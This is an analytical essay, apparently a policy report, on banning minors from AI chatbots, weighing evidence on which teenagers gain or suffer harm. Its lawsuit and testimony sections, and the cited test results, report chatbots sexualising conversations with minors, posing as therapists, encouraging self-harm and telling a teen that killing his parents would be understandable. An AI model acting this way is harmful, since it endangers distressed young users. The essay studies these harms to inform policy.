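
Unlike a chatbot, social media connects teenagers to each other, so the effect of losing it depends on whether their friends lose it too. A teenager who is the only one in a group to lose Instagram misses the jokes and plans, but if the whole group loses it, they can move elsewhere together. One Australian parent told eSafety that their daughter had swapped phone numbers with her friends before the ban and set up a WhatsApp group.

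The ban may also have eased the pressure to use social media. The share of children who agreed that those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. A chatbot ban would bring less of this benefit. A teenager who talks to a chatbot at night about a panic attack would lose about as much help whether or not classmates lost access too.

Friends can also move to a new app and remain the same friends, but a chatbot character can't always be transferred. The Reddit user, for example, could only recreate a companion. A teenager who just wants something to listen could switch to another chatbot in minutes, if the law still allowed access to one. We therefore can't learn much from Australian surveys about the grief of losing a particular companion, and most of the children surveyed had not lost their friends.

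The lessons about enforcement apply better to chatbots. When a law lets companies choose their own age checks, most underage users can keep their access for months, whatever the product. Stricter checks can have more effect. Barnes and colleagues cite research finding that access to pornographic websites in Britain fell by 30% to 50% after age checks were introduced, though subscriptions to some VPNs also surged.

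### How evasion changes who pays

A ban's two kinds of error affect different teenagers. It over-restricts those who obey it or can't get past it, and it may leave those who evade it with less protection than they had before.

The simplest way to evade a ban is to pose as an adult, which can remove safeguards meant for minors. A 15-year-old who enters a false birthdate may get the adult version of a chatbot. A context-sensitive policy would have given the same teenager a reason to enter their real age. A similar problem has arisen with YouTube in Australia, where one of CYDA's respondents complained that under-16s who watch without an account have no parental controls and that the site can't adjust to what suits them. A teenager who builds a chatbot at home gets only the safeguards already in the underlying model and any they add themselves.

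Evasion also makes it harder for adults to help. Among Australian 10-to-12-year-olds who used social media, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 35.4% to 49.1%. Children may have hidden their use, or parents may have assumed the law had ended it. Few chatbot users in RAND's survey had told a trusted adult, and a ban would give the rest another reason to keep quiet, including after a conversation that frightened them.

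The teenagers who don't evade a ban aren't necessarily the ones who most need the ban. One Australian child, left out while friends stayed on Instagram, complained that "just because I follow the rules I miss out". As checks get stricter, evading them may take an older friend's account, a parent's help, a private device or an adult's identity document. All of these are harder to get for a teenager who shares a family computer and has nobody to ask. Many isolated teenagers are in this position, and they may also find a chatbot hardest to replace.

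Teenagers who are more determined to keep using a chatbot are more likely to get round a ban. Suppose that 100 teenagers use a chatbot, 80 of them casually and 20 with a strong attachment. Half of the casual users get round a ban, as do 18 of the 20 attached ones. The ban then stops 42 teenagers, but 40 of them are casual users who lose little by stopping and were probably at little risk. Nearly all the attached users continue to use the chatbot, now posing as adults.

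If attached users are mostly isolated and have nobody to help them, perhaps only 8 of the 20 get around the ban and continue in secret. The other 12 lose access and suffer badly from withdrawal. The Australian surveys can't show which scenario is closer to the truth, because most children there kept their accounts with little effort.

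## Which teenagers are most at risk of harm from chatbots?

Teenagers who are anxious or get on poorly with their families seem more drawn than others to chatbots that sound like friends, which probably puts them at greater risk. But nobody has measured how often chatbots harm teenagers in any group. The evidence comes mainly from an experiment on what children prefer, Reddit posts by users who were worried about themselves, and testimony from parents whose children died or were badly hurt.

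### Four harms and whom they can reach

Concern about minors centres on four harms:

- *Emotional reliance*: a teenager turns to a chatbot so often to cope with feelings that stopping is hard.
- *Displaced relationships*: the chatbot takes up time that would have gone to friends and family, or makes real people seem disappointing.
- *Sexual content*: a chatbot starts or continues a sexual conversation with a minor.
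- *Failures over self-harm*: a chatbot encourages self-harm, or misses signs that a user is in danger.

These harms don't all threaten the same teenagers. Missing signs of suicidal thoughts can harm only teenagers who are already in distress, but sexual content can reach any teenager. In Namvarpour and colleagues' study of 3,930 Reddit posts, one user's character continued with sexual language after the user said they were underage. Another user's character, set up as a parent, kept turning the relationship sexual. A teenager who wants a substitute parent may be unhappy at home, but a happy teenager who was only making up a story could get the same replies.

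Tests in 2025 found that some chatbots often mishandled self-harm. Torney (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony* that when Common Sense Media tested Meta's chatbot using accounts that posed as teenagers, the chatbot gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five conversations that clearly involved self-harm or suicide. JCOTS reports that in a test of 25 chatbots with simulated adolescent crises, general-purpose chatbots recognised the need for professional help in 90% of cases, while companion chatbots did so in only 40%.

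JCOTS also cites an analysis of chat logs from 19 people who reported severe psychological harm after long chatbot use. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm 56.4% of the time and encouraged or facilitated it almost 10% of the time. Typical users probably get better replies, since the analysis covered only people who reported harm.

Milder bad experiences are common. About a third of the teenagers who had used AI companions told Common Sense Media that something the product said or did had made them uncomfortable. Since 72% of American 13-to-17-year-olds had used one, that is roughly a quarter of the age group. Most of these teenagers presumably came to no lasting harm, so the group at serious risk must be much smaller, and the survey can't show who is in it.

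### Who prefers a chatbot that sounds like a friend?

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) ran the most direct test of which young people a friend-like chatbot attracts. They recruited 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 online in the United States and showed everyone two short transcripts in random order. In both, a pupil complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and the chatbot suggests talking to the classmates about it.

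In the "relational" transcript, the chatbot claims to care, promises it will always be there to listen and tells the pupil it is proud. In the "transparent" one, it is kind but points out that AI has no feelings, and it talks about what many students experience. The two are almost the same length, at 175 and 179 words.

Of the adolescents, 66.8% preferred the relational style, compared with 53.4% of parents choosing for their child. The transparent style was preferred by 13.8% of adolescents and 28.8% of parents, and the rest liked both equally. These percentages exclude people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot. If the 31 adolescents who gave those answers are included, about 60% of adolescents preferred the relational style.

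The adolescents felt emotionally closer to the relational chatbot than to the plainer one (3.62 against 2.83 on a five-point scale) and trusted it more (3.95 against 3.64). Kim and colleagues conclude that the two seemed about equally helpful, so a plainer chatbot might cause less attachment without being less useful. The evidence for equal helpfulness is weaker than this suggests, because the relational chatbot scored 0.41 points higher on helpfulness, a wider gap than the one for trust, although only the difference in trust was statistically significant. A design rule like New York's, which makes chatbots less warm towards minors, may therefore also make chatbots less helpful to them.

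Kim and colleagues then compared the children who preferred each style. On the scales in the table, the reference population averages 50, and about two-thirds of people score between 40 and 60.

| | Preferred relational style | Preferred transparent style |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of family relationships, rated by parents | 46.6 | 51.9 |
| Anxiety, rated by the child | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Stress, rated by the child | 55.8 | 51.6 |

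Children who preferred the relational style also had poorer relationships with their peers than those who liked both styles. The differences in family relationships, peer relationships and anxiety remained after adjustment for how much the children used chatbots and for diagnoses such as autism and depression. Symptoms of depression did not differ significantly, but parents rated these symptoms and can miss them.

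The result for isolation was also weak. The children answered eight questions about feeling left out or lacking company. Those who preferred the relational style scored somewhat higher, but no difference between any two groups was statistically significant. So the study is stronger evidence for a link with anxiety and family trouble than for a link with isolation.

Most children preferred the friendly, relational chatbot. They were about average in anxiety and only slightly below average in family relationships, so these results don't show that friendly chatbots attract a troubled minority. The unusual group was the roughly 35 children who preferred the transparent style, and they were calmer than most.

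Boys rated the relational chatbot higher than girls did for trust and closeness, even though girls reported more stress and anxiety. In RAND's survey, boys ask chatbots for support less often than girls do, but the boys who do ask may become attached more easily. Younger children also trusted the relational chatbot slightly more than older ones did. Similarly, Common Sense Media, cited by JCOTS, found that 13- and 14-year-olds trust what chatbots tell them more than older teenagers do. All the correlations in the experiment were small, so age and sex poorly predict how any one child will react.

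The study's main limitation is that it measured which of two transcripts children preferred, not whether using a chatbot harmed them. The children read someone else's conversation and never talked to either chatbot. A child who likes the warmer replies might use such a chatbot more and come to rely on it, or might enjoy it and move on. The sample was also unusual, since 58% of the children had used a companion app, far above Pew's figure for Character.AI.

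### What worried users describe

Reddit posts give a better idea of what reliance looks like. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, analysed 318 posts from a Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. The posts date from January 2023 to April 2025, before the company closed open-ended chat to minors. The researchers, most of them at Drexel University, looked for six signs of behavioural addiction that others had already used to study gaming and social media:

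- *Conflict* means that use clashes with what the user wants or ought to do. In 60 posts, users were frustrated that they couldn't cut down, and in 40 they put the app before everything else.
- *Salience* means that the chatbot dominates the user's thoughts and routines. Users described attachment to characters in 43 posts, and lost relationships or growing isolation in 24.
- *Withdrawal* means distress when use stops or changes. Updates upset users in 22 posts, and in five users kept thinking about the app after quitting.
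- *Tolerance* means that use grows over time. One user's screen time reached 89 hours in a week.
- *Relapse* means going back after quitting, as users did in 15 posts.
- *Mood modification* means using the chatbot to feel better, which came up in 13 posts.

A teenager can show some of these signs without being in trouble. Anyone seeking comfort hopes for mood modification, and conflict can come from embarrassment as well as from harm. One user asked whether spending so much time on the app was really bad if it brought joy. Other posts show trouble more clearly, such as one by a pupil who had skipped classes to use Character.AI and asked how to stop.

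The later study by Namvarpour and colleagues describes additional harms that a parent or teacher might not notice. One user did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it, because they were thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as if it would hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that it wasn't real. Some users had trouble telling whether a memory came from life or from a chat. Knowing that the chatbot was artificial did not prevent attachment, so the regular reminders that many bills require may do little for teenagers who are already attached.

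Posts like these can show that a harm happens, how it develops and what users blame for it, but not how common it is. The researchers found the 318 posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach", so although 19% of the posts expressed frustration about use, the share among all teenage users could be far lower. The posts came from 291 accounts on a forum with more than 2.5 million members of all ages. Teenagers who use the app happily have little reason to write about addiction, and some of those in the worst trouble may not write at all.

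The later study covers over twelve times as many posts but has the same problem, so it provides a wider range of stories but no better estimate of how often they occur. It makes no claim about prevalence or causes.

In the 318 posts, users gave emotional reasons for starting to use chatbots, such as coping, loneliness or poor mental health, about four times as often as they mentioned creativity or boredom (76 mentions against 18). By contrast, Pew found that far more American teenagers in general use chatbots for fun than for emotional support. This suggests that teenagers who start using a chatbot for comfort are more likely to come to rely on it than those who start for fun.

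The comparison is rough because Pew asked about all chatbots, a search for words like "attach" favours emotional stories, and at least 224 of the 318 posts contained none of these reasons. But the details in the posts suggest the same conclusion. One user had left school at 15 after seeing many therapists, another had ADHD, and several had created characters to stand in for a parent.

### The teenagers in the lawsuits

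The most serious harms appear in lawsuits and parents' testimony. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) records a hearing that September at which three parents each blamed a chatbot company for what had happened to their son.

The Florida boy in KQED's report was Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in 2024, aged 14. Garcia described him as a quiet, gentle boy who loved making his brothers and sister laugh. Character.AI chatbots engaged him in sexual role-play and posed as romantic partners and licensed psychotherapists. Garcia said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to get help from a person. Little Apple Post (2025) reports that he became increasingly isolated from his real life while using Character.AI.

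A Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe said her autistic son was a happy, social teenager, close to his siblings, before he downloaded Character.AI. Within months he was having daily panic attacks, had withdrawn from the family and was harming himself. According to Doe, the chatbot encouraged the self-harm, turned him against his parents and told him that killing them would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. The family had also used parental controls and kept him off social media. At the time of the hearing, he was living in a residential treatment centre.

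The third case involved a general-purpose chatbot. In *Written Testimony*, Raine (2025) blames months of conversations with ChatGPT for the death of his son Adam, who took his own life in April 2025 at 16. According to Torney, Adam first used ChatGPT for his education, asking about college majors and careers, and gradually turned to it for emotional support. Adam's parents claim that it isolated him (Bloomberg Government, *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing*, 2025).

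IAPP's *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* reports that another family sued Character.AI over the suicide of a 13-year-old on the day of the hearing. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, according to JCOTS, though they may not all involve minors.

The parents in these accounts describe boys, one of them autistic, who had close families and became isolated while using chatbots. If they are right, a teenager can be at risk without having seemed lonely or vulnerable beforehand.

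That conclusion warrants caution. A family that sues has to show that the chatbot contributed to the harm, and a history of distress would help the company argue that something else was responsible. Parents may also not have known how their child felt, since few young people who ask chatbots for advice tell a trusted adult. But a parent is well placed to notice that a child has stopped eating or talking to the family, and saved conversations can show what the chatbot wrote. The cases are strong evidence that chatbots sometimes respond dangerously to a teenager in crisis, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened to that teenager without a chatbot.

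They also can't provide a rate of harm for teenagers in general or for any group of them. Calculating one requires knowing how many teenagers used chatbots in a similar way, including those who came to no harm. Suppose four of ten known cases involve isolated teenagers. Their risk is six times that of other users if they make up 10% of users, but the same if they make up 40%.

The known cases are probably not typical either. A case usually becomes known because a family finds the conversations, connects them to what happened and speaks publicly or sues. Inattentive parents are less likely to do this, so the public record may leave out some of the most isolated victims. Only the content of the conversations can suggest that a chatbot played a part in a suicide, because most American teenagers use chatbots, and many of those who die by suicide will have used one even if chatbots have no effect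 on suicide.

### Does distress lead to use, or use to distress?

Several kinds of evidence link emotional use of chatbots with distress. Chatbots may cause the distress, or teenagers who are already unhappy may seek them out. A separate problem, such as parental neglect, may also leave a teenager both lonely and free to spend all night online.

If distressed teenagers are more likely to use chatbots, that alone could produce a large difference in distress between users and non-users. For example, if 200 of 1,000 teenagers are distressed, and 40% of them try a companion chatbot for comfort while 10% of the others try it for fun, the chatbot has 80 distressed users and 80 others. Half of its users are distressed, compared with 120 of the 840 non-users, or 14%. In a survey, users would be 3.5 times as likely as non-users to be distressed, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone's mood.

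Distress probably does lead to chatbot use. Kim and colleagues cite research in which anxiety and depression at age 13 predicted using technology for company and escape, which can in turn increase dependence on AI. One Reddit user went from occasional to daily use as they became depressed. In 18 of the 318 posts, users cut down once they had more of a social life, such as after making friends or starting a relationship, as one would expect if they had been using chatbots because they were lonely.

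Other posts suggest that the effect runs in the opposite direction. One user stopped answering the friend who had introduced them to Character.AI. Another was too nervous to ask people for closeness, so they chose romantic, parental and best-friend characters instead, and ended up feeling even more isolated. The two effects can also reinforce each other. Several users decided the app was bad for them and deleted it, but reinstalled it whenever they felt low.

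Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their results are compatible with either direction of causation. The findings on Surgo's emotionally entangled superusers and Rithm's private processors are too, since both surveys questioned people only once. Trials that randomly assign people to use chatbots can distinguish between the two directions, but most studies so far have been short.

JCOTS reviewed this research in August 2026 and found little evidence of a causal effect that holds across the population. It judged that growing evidence links chatbot use with emotional and relational harms, but that small or unrepresentative samples, short studies and constantly changing products make it hard to show what causes them. It called the evidence on minors limited. That seems fair, though a lack of proof in such a new field does not show that chatbots are safe.

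JCOTS and the American Psychological Association still think minors may be at higher risk than adults, mainly because of what is known about adolescent development. JCOTS points to impulse control and critical thinking, which are still maturing. In *Written Testimony* for the association, Prinstein (2025) argued that decades of research on adolescents already reveal the urgent risks, so Congress need not wait for long-term studies of chatbots. Adolescent development is a reasonable argument for protecting minors as a group, but it can't show which of them need protection most, because every teenager has a developing brain.

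Whether the distress or the chatbot use came first may not matter much in a crisis. If distressed teenagers seek out chatbots, a dangerous reply is more likely to reach someone at risk, and a ban could prevent that reply even if it did nothing about the distress. But if heavy use also makes teenagers lonelier, those who are content today are at risk too, and a policy that applied only after signs of distress appeared would protect them too late.

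## Are the teenagers who would lose most also the ones most at risk?

Isolated teenagers probably have more to gain from chatbots than other teenagers do, and are also at greater risk from them. This looks doubtful for LGBTQ teenagers as a whole, and hardly anyone has tested it for rural teenagers. It is harder to determine whether the same individuals both benefit and come to harm. Very few studies have tried, although the choice between a ban and its alternatives depends on the answer.

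### Group overlap and individual overlap

*Group overlap* means that the group that gains most from access is also the group harmed most. *Individual overlap* means that the same people both gain and are harmed. Group overlap can occur without individual overlap. For example, a chatbot might help some of the lonely pupils at a school through bad nights and draw others away from the few friends they have.

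In an invented example, 1,000 teenagers use a chatbot, and 100 of them are isolated. Of the isolated users, 60 gain 10 points each and 20 suffer a harm of 40 points each. Of the other 900, 450 gain 1 point each and 9 suffer a harm of 40 points each.

| | 100 isolated users | 900 other users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 60 × 10 = 600 | 450 × 1 = 450 | 1,050 |
| Harms | 20 × 40 = 800 | 9 × 40 = 360 | 1,160 |
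| Net | −200 | +90 | −110 |

Isolated users make up 10% of the total but account for 57% of the gains and 69% of the harms, so the group that would lose most from a ban overlaps strongly with the group most at risk.

A ban that everyone obeyed would score zero, and open access would produce a net loss of 110 points. A ban that exempted only isolated teenagers would do worse than either, with a net loss of 200. Giving access to everyone except isolated teenagers would do best, with a net gain of 90, so a government that set access by group and went by the totals would exclude the teenagers who have the most to gain.

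That result depends on how often the chatbot harms users. If a safer design cut the number of isolated users harmed from 20 to 10, their total would change from −200 to +200, and the exemption would be better than the ban.

The table doesn't show whether the 20 isolated users who came to harm are among the 60 who gained. If they are different people, a perfect screening test could keep out the 20 and leave the 60 with all their gains. If the 20 are among the 60, the totals stay the same, but each of those 20 gains 10 points and loses 40. Keeping them out would prevent 800 points of harm but also remove 200 points of benefit. No way of sorting people could then preserve all the gains and prevent all the harms. Only changing the conversations could do both, for example by having the chatbot still calm a girl down at midnight but no longer flirt with her.

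These two cases would look the same in an ordinary survey, because in both, 60% of isolated users would say that the chatbot had helped them and 20% that it had harmed them. To distinguish the cases, a researcher would have to count the users who gave both answers. They would make up 0% of isolated users if no one was both helped and harmed, 20% if everyone who was harmed was also helped, and about 12% if gain and harm were unrelated.

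In Surgo's survey of 13-to-24-year-olds, over two-thirds of those who had used AI for their mental health reportedly called it helpful, and one in three wished they had not used it. These figures don't show how many people were in both groups. There could be almost no overlap, or AI could have helped everyone who regretted using it. Timing can also hide overlap, because a teenager who feels better in January and can't stop by June will report only the benefit in a March survey.

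### Do lonelier users gain more?

In the clearest test, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 977 distressed university students in Israel, aged 18 to 32, to a therapy chatbot called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list for twelve weeks. Compared with the waiting list, Kai lowered anxiety by 2.92 points on a 21-point scale among very lonely students and by 1.14 points among those who were not lonely. Lonely students also improved more in depression (2.11 points against 1.23) and well-being (9.42 against 4.88 on a 100-point scale).

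Lonely students used Kai for 124 minutes a week, about twice as long as the 61 minutes other students spent. In an exploratory analysis, heavier use accounted for the greater improvement among students who were lonely, poorly supported or insecure in their relationships.

The trial also measured perceived social support, which is closer to isolation than loneliness is, but support made much less difference than loneliness did. Anxiety fell by 2.65 points among students with low support and by 2.11 among those with high support, and support made no significant difference to the other results.

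My invented example would therefore be too lopsided if—

and this is only a guess—isolated teenagers responded as these students did. In the example, the average isolated user gains twelve times as much as the average other user (6 points against 0.5). In the trial, very lonely students gained about two and a half times as much as students who were not lonely, and poorly supported students gained only about a quarter more than well-supported ones.

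Kai is also a much safer product than the ones most teenagers use. It teaches exercises from established therapies, and licensed clinicians review messages that suggest a crisis. The researchers excluded acutely suicidal students and measured symptoms and well-being, but not dependence on the chatbot. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* treats symptom relief from structured therapy chatbots as stronger evidence than the claims made for companion chatbots, but only as evidence about therapy chatbots.

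The results for companions are mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. The paper also describes a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. Thirty of them volunteered that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts, and they were more likely than the rest to be depressed.

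Thirty unprompted remarks with no comparison group can't show that Replika saved anyone. But if even a few of them are accurate, suicidal users have the most to gain from a chatbot, and they are also the users it can fail most badly. Neuroscience News' *Young People Turn to AI for Mental Health Support* reports that in a survey of 675 students at two American colleges, suicidal students had about twice the odds of other students of using AI for their mental health.

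Distressed young people are not necessarily isolated, however. Neuroscience News' *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24. Those who had recently used a chatbot for their mental health had more symptoms of depression and anxiety than others, but they were also more likely to talk to friends and family about mental health.

### Do lonelier users also suffer more?

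OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial on this question, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults, with an average age of 39.9, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Everyone used the chatbot, so the trial can compare ways of using it but can't show whether people would have been better off without it.

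People who started out lonelier were still lonelier at the end, but the gap had narrowed by about 12%. That could mean they benefited most. It could also be regression to the mean, in which people who score unusually high on one test tend to score closer to average on the next.

Other exploratory results suggest greater risk for some vulnerable users. People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier after four weeks, and so were those who avoided their own emotions. Fang and colleagues report that personal conversations reduced socialising among people who already socialised little. But people who were more dependent on chatbots at the start became less dependent if the researchers had assigned them personal topics or the more expressive voice. These effects were small, and a vulnerable user could do worse on one measure and better on another.

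Longer studies suggest that isolation and chatbot use may each increase the other. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation on a single survey question. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they later felt. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

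Isolated users may suffer more harm simply because more of them use chatbots as companions. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Those with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use it mainly for companionship, and people who did so had lower well-being. But the researchers found no evidence that companionship use strengthened or weakened the link between a small social network and low well-being.

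*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the same platform, apparently all adults, and heard back from 439 of them about twelve months later. Those who were still heavily engaged spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. The effects were tiny, and the study measured in-person contact and final well-being in the same survey, so it can't show whether the lower contact or the lower well-being came first.

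The closest thing to an experimental ban is a trial by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). They blocked AI assistants for 625 American ChatGPT users, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. The longer break lowered loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the shorter one, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The difference was still there two weeks after the break ended and was larger for people who had used ChatGPT longer.

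This is good evidence that some adults would be slightly less lonely without chatbots, even though most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. It is weaker evidence about those who would lose most from a ban, because the researchers recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded anyone who relied on it for support, and their main comparisons were not between lonelier and less lonely users. When people in the two-week group described their social lives during the break, 41.5% of the responses mentioned improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a worse or mixed experience. A ban justified by the average effect would still hurt some of the people whose experience was worse or mixed.

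One study casts doubt on using loneliness to identify who is at risk. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, questioned 114 adults a year after they took part in an experiment with chatbots. Loneliness at the start did not predict who later had trouble controlling their use, but people's reasons for using AI did, especially when they went on to use it to manage their feelings.

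The study had 114 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of loneliness. The questionnaire also counts using AI to relieve anxiety as a sign of a problem, so part of the link between emotional use and problematic use comes from the scoring. Still, if the finding holds up, how a teenager uses a chatbot is a better warning sign than how lonely the teenager was beforehand.

### Can a chatbot help and harm the same person?

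In the Israeli trial, lonely people who used the chatbot heavily tended to improve. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. The products differ, and lonely people may have chosen to talk to ChatGPT for longer. But the same habit may also relieve anxiety while displacing time with friends, in which case the same person would be both helped and harmed.

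A few studies hint that the teenagers who would lose most are also the ones most at risk. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt more supported by AI were less lonely in the next survey. They also became more anxious about social situations, which in turn predicted more loneliness. These are averages across the sample, so the students who became more anxious may not have been the ones who became less lonely. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of companion users, found the most problematic use in two clusters, "lonely moderate users" and "fulfilled dependent users". The second label suggests that some people's chatbot use is problematic even though they are content with their lives.

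Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer by tracking individuals. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and varied how strongly it tried to build a relationship. For each person, they measured whether "liking" (finding the chatbot engaging and likeable) and "wanting" (feeling sad when conversations ended) rose or fell:

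- 45.2% came to like it more and want it more.
- 23.0% came to want it more while liking it less, which the researchers consider a sign of dependency.
- 18.1% came to like it less and want it less.
- 13.8% came to like it more without wanting it more.

An average across all these people would hide the 23%, but many of them would probably have shown the same pattern with a colder chatbot. The published odds imply a rate of about 25% for chatbots that sought a relationship and 21% for those that avoided one. Wanting and liking also differ from harm and benefit, and four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health.

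The trial suggests that changing the conversations could work. Relationship-seeking chatbots made people 6 points sadder at parting on a 100-point scale, but people did not find them more helpful. For these adults, a less relationship-seeking chatbot would have reduced attachment with little loss of usefulness. Kim and colleagues' results for 11-to-15-year-olds are less clear on usefulness.

### How much of this applies to minors?

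Apart from Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which children only read transcripts, all of the trials above appear to have studied adults, and a 14-year-old may react differently. Fang and colleagues found that older participants became slightly more dependent on the chatbot than younger ones, but that is not a sound basis for predicting how children would respond. Reviews can also mix age groups. For example, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) set out to combine trials on adolescents and young adults.

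*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of what minors do with chatbots. It analyses what 3,363 Americans under 18 typed into AI apps on devices with a parental monitoring app. The study counts use in app-days, each of which is one child's use of one app on one day. Children used AI as a tool on 62% of app-days, for sexual role-play on 15% and for violent content on 15%. Sexual and violent content was relatively more common among younger users.

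These are shares of days, not of children, so a few heavy users could account for many of those days. The researchers knew the children's ages but nothing else about them, and did not measure their well-being. They therefore can't say whether the children in sexual role-play were isolated, or whether the same children sought comfort on one day and took part in a violent story on another. The same kind of data could show whether those children overlap, because it follows each child over time.

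### Isolated, LGBTQ and rural teenagers

The evidence that the teenagers who would lose most are also the ones most at risk is strongest for isolated teenagers. Lonely adults gained most from a supervised chatbot, people with small social networks more often use companion chatbots in the way associated with low well-being, and surveys of young people find heavy emotional use among some of those with nobody to turn to. Together, these findings suggest that the two groups overlap among minors, but they don't prove it. Many isolated teenagers don't use chatbots at all, so they neither benefit from them nor are harmed by them.

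The gains and harms may also come from different products. If isolated teenagers benefit mainly from chatbots like Kai and come to harm mainly on chatbots like Character.AI, a rule that distinguishes between products could preserve much of the benefit. ChatGPT makes this difficult because most young people seek support there, and it has also featured in some of the worst cases.

For LGBTQ teenagers as a whole, the overlap between losing most and being most at risk is doubtful, because they seem to use chatbots less riskily than their peers and often avoid them. In the college survey that Neuroscience News describes, students who never used AI were also more often non-binary or LGBQ+. Transgender and non-binary people may again be different. In the 2025 Character.AI study, non-binary adults were more likely than women to use the platform mainly for companionship, but used it less intensively.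 In the year-long study, their odds of still using it at the end were about a third of women's. They seem to be drawn to companions and then to leave them, which one wouldn't expect of a group at high risk of dependence. Both results concern adults, and neither shows whether those who left had got what they wanted.

Rural teenagers barely appear in this research. RAND found no sign that rural young people seek advice from chatbots more often, and nobody seems to have compared how often chatbots harm rural and urban teenagers. An isolated rural teenager may well face the same mix of gains and risks as an isolated teenager in a city, but the reason would be isolation, and living in a rural area is a poor indicator of that.

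### What data would decide it

The most useful study would follow the same minors for a year or more. It would establish at the start who they can turn to for support, record their chatbot conversations with consent, and ask repeatedly about benefits, reliance and time with friends. Maheux and colleagues call for research that pairs records of use with measures of well-being.

A study would not have to be enormous to detect whether the teenagers who benefit are also the ones who experience milder harms. Suppose that 60% of isolated teenagers benefit and 20% become reliant. Among 500 of them, about 60 would fall into both groups if benefit and reliance were unrelated. If the actual overlap were close to 100, nearly every reliant teenager would also have benefited, and if it were close to zero, almost none would have.

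Severe harm is much harder to study this way. If isolated teenagers are 10% of users and one in 500 of them comes to serious harm each year, researchers would have to follow 50,000 users for a year to expect ten cases among the isolated teenagers. It would be more practical to start with teenagers known to have been seriously harmed and use the logs companies already hold to compare their chats with those of similar teenagers who came to no harm.

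It is also hard to tell how a chatbot affects a particular teenager. A randomised trial measures the average effect, but observes each person only with the chatbot or only without it. Researchers could learn more by switching one person's access off and on several times and checking whether they consistently do better without it. That would be reasonable for casual users, but risky for a teenager who is deeply attached to a chatbot.

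Researchers also need to study whether the same conversations cause both the benefit and the harm. If a teenager benefits from talking through a quarrel but is harmed by romantic role-play, a policy can allow the first and block the second. But if the same comforting replies help a teenager cope with a bad night and also make it harder to stop chatting, even a well-designed chatbot can't remove all of the harm without losing some of the comfort.

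## Whom do the alternatives to a ban fail?

The alternatives to a ban also fail some teenagers more than others. Under a context-sensitive teen policy, the chatbot's provider has to identify minors, detect when a conversation becomes dangerous, decide how far to involve parents and limit what the chatbot writes. Mistakes at each step can affect different teenagers.

### Establishing a user's age

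Bans and teen policies equally need age checks, but a mistake has different effects under each. A 17-year-old mistaken for an adult gets around a ban, or under a teen policy gets a chatbot without the teen safeguards. An adult mistaken for a 17-year-old loses the chatbot altogether under a ban, but only some of its features under a teen policy.

The simplest age check asks users for their birthdate and accepts whatever they enter, so its limits apply only to teenagers who answer truthfully. Ambrose describes this method as easy to falsify but minimally invasive.

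A document check uses a passport or driving licence to confirm that a user meets the age limit. It is more accurate, but as Ambrose points out, users have to reveal their identity and not all adults have government ID. If the limit is 18, the check is meant to exclude minors, so most of the people it wrongly excludes are adults, including some who have just turned 18. A transgender 18-year-old whose licence has an old name and photo could fail if the service compares the licence with a selfie. A policy with different rules at 13 and 16 would also lead to minors being wrongly excluded, since many are too young to drive and may not have a passport.

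Face estimation uses a selfie instead of documents. Software trained on photos of people of known age estimates how old the user is. Because the estimate is rough, a service can add a buffer. Under a "Challenge-25" rule, anyone who appears to be 25 or older passes an 18-plus check, and everyone else has to prove their age another way.

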